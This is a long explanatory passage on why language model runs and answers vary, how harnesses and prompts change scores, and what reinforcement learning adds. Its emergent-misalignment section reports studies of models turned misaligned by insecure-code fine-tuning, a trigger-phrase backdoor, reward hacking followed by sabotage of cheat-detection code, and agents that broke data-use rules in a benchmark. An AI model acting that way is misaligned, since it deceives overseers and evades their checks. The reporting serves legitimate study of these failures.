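Training runs can get similar average scores even when chance determines much of what each one learns. Suppose a test covers 10,000 facts equally, and each run learns each fact independently with a probability of one half. Two runs would differ on about 5,000 facts, but the standard deviation of their scores would be only half a percentage point.

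The ten models also can't show whether chance affects a sudden jump on MMLU, because all of them still scored no better than random guessing when training ended. The same team trained a single model with 13 billion weights whose MMLU score jumped after about 800 billion tokens, nearly four times as much text as each of the ten was trained on.

Other repeated runs have been less stable. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds, and reports large differences in test accuracy even when the order of the data was fixed. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight small language models never reached the normal loss. The other five finished with losses between 2.94 and 2.98, and the worst of the three finished at 3.68.

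Some of the variation in test scores between training runs comes from chance in which questions the test includes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, 1,000 times each, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited number of test questions. The larger model was less reliable, with figures of 2.24 and 2.08, and most of its variation came from real differences between the trained models.

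Chance can also mislead developers who compare training methods. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a model on artificial sequences before ordinary text helps. Across three random seeds, the average test score rose by 1.7 to 1.9 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a single run could have suggested that the method either hurt or helped grammar.

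Later training by trial and error can also split runs into clusters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), six of eight runs learned to solve a broad set of equations. The other two stalled, and at least 85% of the equations they solved came from the easiest class.

### What repeated runs leave unknown

Almost nobody trains a model of the largest size twice, because one run costs so much. The largest models in these repeated experiments had 7 billion weights, while estimates for the strongest commercial models are in the trillions. In most of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, larger models were more likely to succeed. If that trend continues, very large models may acquire most familiar abilities in nearly every run. Chance would then matter most for the newest abilities, which only some runs of that size would acquire and which developers most want to predict.

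Replacing a few layers is only a partial substitute for a second training run. The 80 versions of Qwen2.5 started with nearly all the same weights, so they shared the same early pretraining. If language models resemble the image networks studied by Kwok and colleagues, chance has the greatest effect during that period. The method could therefore underestimate how much two full training runs would differ. It could also overestimate the difference, because putting random numbers into a trained model damages it in a way that ordinary training does not.

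## Why one trained model gives different answers to the same question

A chatbot can answer the same question differently with the same weights, mainly because the software is designed to pick each token at random, following the model's probabilities. Rounding in the arithmetic causes smaller variations, even when the software always picks the most likely token. Rewording the question adds more variation, and in long tasks, small early differences can determine whether the model succeeds.

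### Sampling

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*. Softmax, the function that also divides up attention, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, which the user or developer chooses. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 52% and 48%. At 0.1, the gap between the scores becomes ten times as large, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

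Even a small chance of picking a less likely token adds up over a long answer. If the software picks the most likely token 99% of the time, fewer than 1% of 500-token answers will contain only the most likely tokens. Most of the resulting differences affect only the wording.

Temperature can also change how well a model does. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, programs that let a language model search files, edit code and run commands until it finishes a task. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and 0. Testing a model only with greedy decoding (temperature 0) can therefore understate what it can do.

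### Rounding and near-ties

In principle, a model at temperature 0 should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, as it does in training. Most software runs language models in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers:

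$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \;\to\; 1.0078 \qquad\qquad 0.0016 + (0.0027 + 1) \;\to\; 1$$

The two small numbers change the total only if the computer adds them together first.

Such errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of the team's experiments, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different computer set-up, the model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% for the same question, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. That word became part of the input for every later token, and the two answers diverged.

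### How other users' requests change an answer

Many people thought the order of the additions varied because of timing. If a graphics chip adds its processors' results as they come in, the order depends on which processor finishes first. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had believed it too.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that timing is not the main cause. When the lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last bit. Training includes at least one common operation whose result can depend on timing, but the calculations that produce text usually include none.

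The number of requests that the server processes together, called the batch size, varies with how many people are using the service. To keep all its processors busy, the software splits sums differently for small and large batches. It might split a sum into several parts and combine them at the end when the batch is small, but do the whole sum on one processor when the batch is large. The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but users can't control what other people send.

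The lab asked a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

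Engineers can fix this by making the software add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They have to change three operations: the one that rescales the numbers between layers, matrix multiplication, and attention. Attention was the hardest to change, because the software often has to split its sums to run fast enough. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

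Repeatable answers take longer to produce. On one graphics chip, a smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version that gave repeatable answers. An improved attention operation reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, another program for running models, had adopted the method.

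### How much rounding matters

The remedy guarantees identical results only on the same type of chip with the same software version. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware too, running four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 set-ups that combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table shows how much each model's accuracy varied between set-ups at temperature 0 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. FP16 is a 16-bit format with smaller rounding errors than BF16, and FP32 uses 32 bits.

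| Model | BF16, standard deviation in points | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to reach a near-tie. The largest figure amounts to fewer than three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a much larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their text. With FP32, only 2.2% of its answers differed.

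FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. LayerCast is a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities themselves. They ran four models 50 times each on four types of chip, mixing the test question with different numbers of other questions. Among the ten likeliest tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% moved by as much as 5 points. Nearly all the sizeable changes affected probabilities between 10% and 90%. Rounding shifted the scores by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax responds unevenly. At a temperature of 1, a small change in a token's score changes its probability at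 the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p\,(1-p)$$

which is 25 times as large at 50% as at 99%. The size of the model made no clear difference, from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Their setups differed in several ways, including the number of chips, so the direction of the effect may depend on the hardware and software.

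At higher temperatures, sampling causes far more variation than rounding does. Rounding changes the probabilities, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it probably also matters for text sampled at these temperatures. But if rounding moves a token from 50% to 52%, it changes about one choice in fifty, whereas two separate random draws at 50% differ half the time.

### The wording of the prompt

Researchers have often reported that small changes in a prompt's format cause large changes in a model's score. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this variation comes from how the answers are graded. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and in details such as whether letters or numbers marked the answer options.

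On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. This grading method compared only the probabilities of the answer options, not the answers the model would have written. A model about to write "The correct answer is B" may give every bare letter a tiny probability, and the grade then depends on small differences between those probabilities. When a second language model judged the full answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the ranking of the four open models became much more stable across templates.

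Human graders largely agreed with the language-model judge. On mathematics problems, a conventional program that could recognise equivalent expressions also gave stable scores, so any kind of careful grading solves the problem.

But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. They gave the same verdict under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. The model gained about as many correct answers as it lost, so its total score barely changed. The researchers relied on greedy decoding to make the answers repeatable, but rounding could still account for some of the changes.

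Rewording the question is a harder test than changing the instructions around it. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from four older language tests, sometimes to make them deliberately confusing. With greedy decoding, Anthropic's Claude was about 80% as accurate on the rewritten questions as on the originals. Some rewrites may have changed the right answer, although the team tried to filter these out.

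These results come mostly from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may handle unusual formats better, but someone who needs a reliable answer to one difficult question should still try more than one wording.

### How differences grow in long tasks

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and at each step an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake that ruins the result. The agent will succeed 36% of the time, and if it attempts the task twice, there is a 46% chance that one attempt will succeed and the other will fail. On a one-step task with the same error rate, that chance is only 4%. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a model that is fairly reliable at each step can still give inconsistent results on a long task.

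Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which an agent had to change part of Django, a tool for building websites. At temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then the agent planned to search for a particular piece of code in one run, and to check the source code more generally in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the problem. The example doesn't prove that the early difference in wording caused the failure, since the runs could have diverged again later.

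Researchers ran each of 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature ten times on the same 500 problems, making 60,000 attempts. Across ten runs with identical settings, the best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The variation was no smaller at temperature 0. That setting delayed the first difference between two runs, in one case from about the 5th token to the 56th, but these tasks go on for thousands of tokens.

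A few points may seem little, but as with repeated training runs, most of the variation cancels out in a total. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of one coding agent whose overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet on 16 of the 32 test points, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. *ORAgentBench* (2026) also reports inconsistent results, for an agent working on planning and scheduling problems. The table compares the share of tasks that agents solved at least once with the share they solved every time:

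| Test | Identical runs | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| *AgentLens* | 5 | 97% | 47% |
| *ORAgentBench*, easy tasks | 3 | 56% | 22% |
| *ORAgentBench*, hard tasks | 3 | 32% | 3% |

DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the first row. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every problem, it would have solved 88% of them at least once and 0.5% every time. The real figures are much closer together because some problems are easy for it and others are too hard, so chance matters most for the problems in between.

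Scores on a single task can vary just as much when partial credit is given. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, describes a long task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. It presents this as a striking case, not a typical one.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated one task far more often, having agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran each of six pairings of an agent program with a language model 52 times. They scored each result by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, which was 0.715 for the original program. Scores from identical runs typically varied by 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 difference between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. A comparison based on three runs of each pairing would put the weaker one ahead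 28% to 44% of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of runs per agent needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *δ* when scores have a standard deviation *σ*:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The typical standard deviation on SWE-bench Verified is 1.5 points, so detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. For the flight task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate 39 to 113 runs. Finding a good program took far fewer runs, since the best of three valid attempts reliably beat a single attempt.

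### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A model that makes the same mistake every time needs a different remedy from one that makes a new mistake each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separate the two with a standard formula:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 12, its squared error is 4, all of it bias. If a second model outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its average squared error is also 4, but all of it is variance. Averaging many of the second model's answers would give a result close to 10, while averaging wouldn't change the first model's error. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

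Researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, inconsistency accounted for a larger share of their errors.

Difficult questions need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain why longer answers are more inconsistent. To test this, the team split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still more inconsistent, though about equally accurate. Length may still not be the cause, because a model may write more when it has started with an unpromising approach. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the inconsistent share, which also suggests that length alone isn't the cause.

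Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to inconsistency stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. This share is the variance divided by the sum of the squared bias and the variance, so it can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. If the squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and the variance from 4 to 2, the share rises from 40% to 67%.

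Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this for the models and tasks they tested. However, the share of error that is random is little guide to how much harm the errors do, because a rare systematic error could be worse than many random ones.

### The case for and against a fixed answer

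Programmers want repeatable answers so that they can tell whether a change to a program caused a change in its output. Repeatability can also help in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. One program usually generates the practice answers and another calculates the weight changes, and the two round numbers differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's performance collapse partway through training. Making the two programs agree exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

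Joshi and colleagues object to making a fixed answer the norm. They argue that a language model produces a range of possible answers, and that testing only one can miss both abilities and dangers. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question 1% of the time, greedy decoding may never show it, but if a million people asked that question with sampling on, about 10,000 would receive it. They would rather developers keep the probabilities of different answers stable and make sure that small changes don't alter an answer's meaning. They accept exact repeatability for debugging, checking software updates and some reinforcement learning.

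The evidence against greedy decoding is weaker than it looks, because the test on the reworded questions compared a single greedy answer with a majority vote among ten sampled answers. The vote did better, but a vote among ten answers has an advantage over one answer whatever the decoding method. A fair test would also have included single sampled answers.

The objection is valid against testing a model only once at temperature 0, but not against the lab's remedy. Consistent arithmetic makes the probabilities repeatable, and software can still sample from them, using a seed to generate the random choices. A developer can try hundreds of seeds to learn what a model might do, then replay any run that needs investigation.

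The flight experiment shows why many runs are necessary. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules about which data it could use, and the seven highest-scoring runs were among them. At that rate, a developer would need 92 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Replaying such a run exactly would require both consistent arithmetic and tools that return the same results each time.

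## How prompting, tools and later training change what a model can do

A model's test score depends partly on the prompt, the tools the model can call, the software that manages its memory and any training after pretraining. The largest GPT-3 model got 80% of three-digit additions right when its prompt contained fifty solved problems, but only 34% when the prompt contained none, with the same weights both times. Elicitation means getting a trained model to show an ability through prompts, tools or a little further training. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it, and a plot of scores against model size can't show which is true.

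### Writing out the steps

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more mathematics problems if the examples in the prompt included the working as well as the answers. This method, which they called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 18% to 57%. Small models gained nothing, and some did slightly worse, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. The team found that the method helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more.

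Writing out steps helps a model because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token. A model that has to give 17 × 24 immediately must do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can read both results and only has to add them. But a mistake in any step can make the answer wrong, which may be why the technique did not help small models.

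The threshold at which models benefit from writing out their steps has clearly fallen far below 100 billion weights. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that models with 3 and 4 billion weights solved 46% and 71% of the problems in MATH500 before the team applied any reinforcement learning. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported 84% for a model with 1.5 billion weights that it had trained on reasoning written by a much larger model. These results don't locate a new threshold, because they don't compare the same model with and without written steps.

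Measured in training compute, the threshold at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to help may have hardly changed since 2022, when it was 10²³ FLOP. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the version with 4 billion weights took about 8.6·10²³ FLOP, well above that threshold and nearly three times as much as the largest GPT-3 model. Developers now also train models to write out their steps without being asked, so most users never need to prompt for them.

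### Are emergent abilities only in-context learning?

Sheng Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that prompting explains most emergent abilities. Researchers had usually measured these abilities with solved examples in the prompt, so a high score might show only that large models can pick up a pattern from examples. Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using models with between 60 million and 175 billion weights. They removed the examples and used models without instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and suitable responses. Only two tasks still showed a jump in performance. One tested the grammar of invented words and the other tested knowledge of Hindu mythology, so the team attributed the jumps to linguistic knowledge and memory.

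Instruction-tuned models did well without examples in the prompt, but mostly on tasks that other models could do when given examples. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning when the prompt contains only an instruction. They reported finding no evidence of reasoning.

The experiments show that earlier tests had mixed several things together, but not that nothing emerged. Wei and colleagues had included prompts with solved examples in their account of emergence from the start, and in-context learning is an ability that models gain abruptly during training. Havlík objects that the debate about in-context learning misses what emergence is, because the abilities arise from many simple components working together regardless. This is a good defence of the claim that nobody designed the abilities into the models, but Lu and colleagues were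 disputing whether the models could reason.

Their negative answer applies to models from 2023 and earlier. Today's best models can play unfamiliar games without solved examples and with little to recall from training. Learning the rules of such a game could also be called in-context learning, but that would make the term so broad that attributing an ability to it would no longer make the ability less impressive.

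### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

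The same weights ran in two different harnesses, ARC Prize's Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program around a model that builds its prompts, carries out its actions and controls which earlier information it receives again. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the record instead of cutting it off when it gets too long.

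ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter harness, % |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is just as clear within each row. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so keeping its earlier work mattered more than thinking longer about each move. The best adapter run also cost less, about $18,800 against $26,100. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but Astra may have put more of its working into the notes when it had no private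 reasoning.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with its finding.

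The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The adapter is closer to how customers use the model. It is also closer to how people play, since human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had itself compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison on that harness is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

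The result changed again when another harness let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would move. The human players had no such help, and ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers now train most reasoning models further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the push that makes attempt *i* more or less likely in future is

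$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over the group of attempts, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are right, each of them gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every push is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would almost always be in this position.

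This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything it could not already do occasionally. Researchers usually test this with pass-at-*k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each on 5% of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate per attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

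Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could produce this result, so the team read the models' solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems they had solved. Of the 25 that the base model had answered, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Programming tests are also hard to pass by luck.

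Zhang and colleagues compared a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights to a copy they had trained by reinforcement learning, to find which changes were responsible for the improvement. Training raised single-attempt success on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90% of the gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% by itself.

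So the base model could do most of the work once the trained model steered it at the right moments. When the researchers instead used the base model's most probable token at those positions, after the same opening, the success rate was only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's tokens. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model something about which choices to make. The base model with the trained model's tokens also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, which fits the view that training had narrowed the range of solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind (2026)* likewise concludes that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

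Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studies a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7. After training, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had practised with, and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills into new reasoning if earlier training had taught each skill separately. Reinforcement learning has more trouble supplying a missing skill. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on basic tasks helped little with harder tasks that needed an operation the practice had not covered.

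Model size and the length of training may matter too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an earlier project, ProRL, in which prolonged training kept widening the range of problems the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but the gains levelled off on others. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights, which began to solve more problems in a first "discovery" phase and then became more reliable at them in a longer second phase. They describe the first phase as unlocking dormant pathways, which suggests the abilities were already in the model and so partly supports the opposing view.

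Cai and colleagues report the largest gain in coverage among these studies, but they combined reinforcement learning with help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts and trained it on about 20 solutions written by the teacher. Reinforcement learning followed. Success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new reasoning, and it shows that a model may need little outside help.

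Much of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do may come from testing on different problems. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Practice on the common digits narrowed what the networks could do, while practice on the rare ones widened it until the networks began to forget the common ones. The researchers argue that language models behave similarly. On unfamiliar tasks, models have little to forget, so new successes show up in pass-at-*k*. On mathematics, which base models were already trained on heavily, forgetting can hide new successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that training helps when a model's most common answer is right and hurts when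 the right answer is present but less common.

The line between adding an ability and making it more frequent is also unclear. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the base model can in principle produce any correct solution. If the probability of a correct solution is one in a million, 1,024 attempts have about a 0.1% chance of finding one, and a training method that raised that probability to 50% would in practice have added an ability. On long tasks, where mistakes accumulate, even a modest gain in reliability per step can have the same effect. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes frequent and sometimes combines known skills in new ways, but users could experience either as a new ability.

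### Emergent misalignment

Later training can also change behaviour that nobody intended to change. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, written without any warning to the user, and then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave practically no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The team discovered the effect by accident and called it emergent misalignment.

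When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not make the model misaligned, so the code alone was not the cause. In another version, the insecure code appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

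In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed that training a model on unsafe code may strengthen a general malicious character instead of one narrow habit. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and someone who secretly hands over unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to such a character. Strengthening this pattern produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced them. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

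Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a model could learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but that becoming generally bad fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the weights. This may explain why training favours the general change, and it resembles the explanation of grokking in which weight decay favours the solution with smaller weights. They also produced the effect in a model with only half a billion weights, so it doesn't require a large model. These explanations came after the discovery, and none includes a formula for how often a newly trained model will misbehave.

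Anthropic found a related effect in reinforcement learning in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave elsewhere, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for a project meant to detect such cheating. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

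## How abilities of large models are forecast from smaller ones

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. Small models cost little, so the obvious approach is to test a series of them on a task and extrapolate from their scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and found that scores improved predictably on only 18 (39%).

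By "predictably" they mean that the scores lie close to a simple curve such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where *y* is the score, *x* is the model's loss on a chosen body of text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that come from the fit. The other 28 tasks departed from it in five ways:

| Shape | Score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction |
| Noisy | Improves, but with a lot of scatter |
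| Trendless | Shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then rises steeply |

Inverse scaling can happen when larger models get better at something that leads to the wrong answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a famous quotation with a different last word. A model that has memorised the quotation may give the usual ending and fail, while a smaller model that hasn't memorised it avoids this mistake. A still larger model may follow the instruction, so the score rises again, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling. A line fitted only to the falling scores will wrongly predict that performance keeps getting worse as models grow.

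The shape of a trend can also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both the 2024 study and a later one, and showed three whose trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the 2024 study but followed a clean curve in the later one. The 2024 study offered fewer answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the later study's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar.

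The text used to measure the loss also matters. When researchers measured loss on C4, a web collection, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another web collection, followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss.

The 39% therefore applies to one collection of models and tests, and better methods might raise it. But the tests were ordinary and widely used, so a developer has no reason to assume that performance on a new task will be predictable.

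### The wrong options in a multiple-choice test

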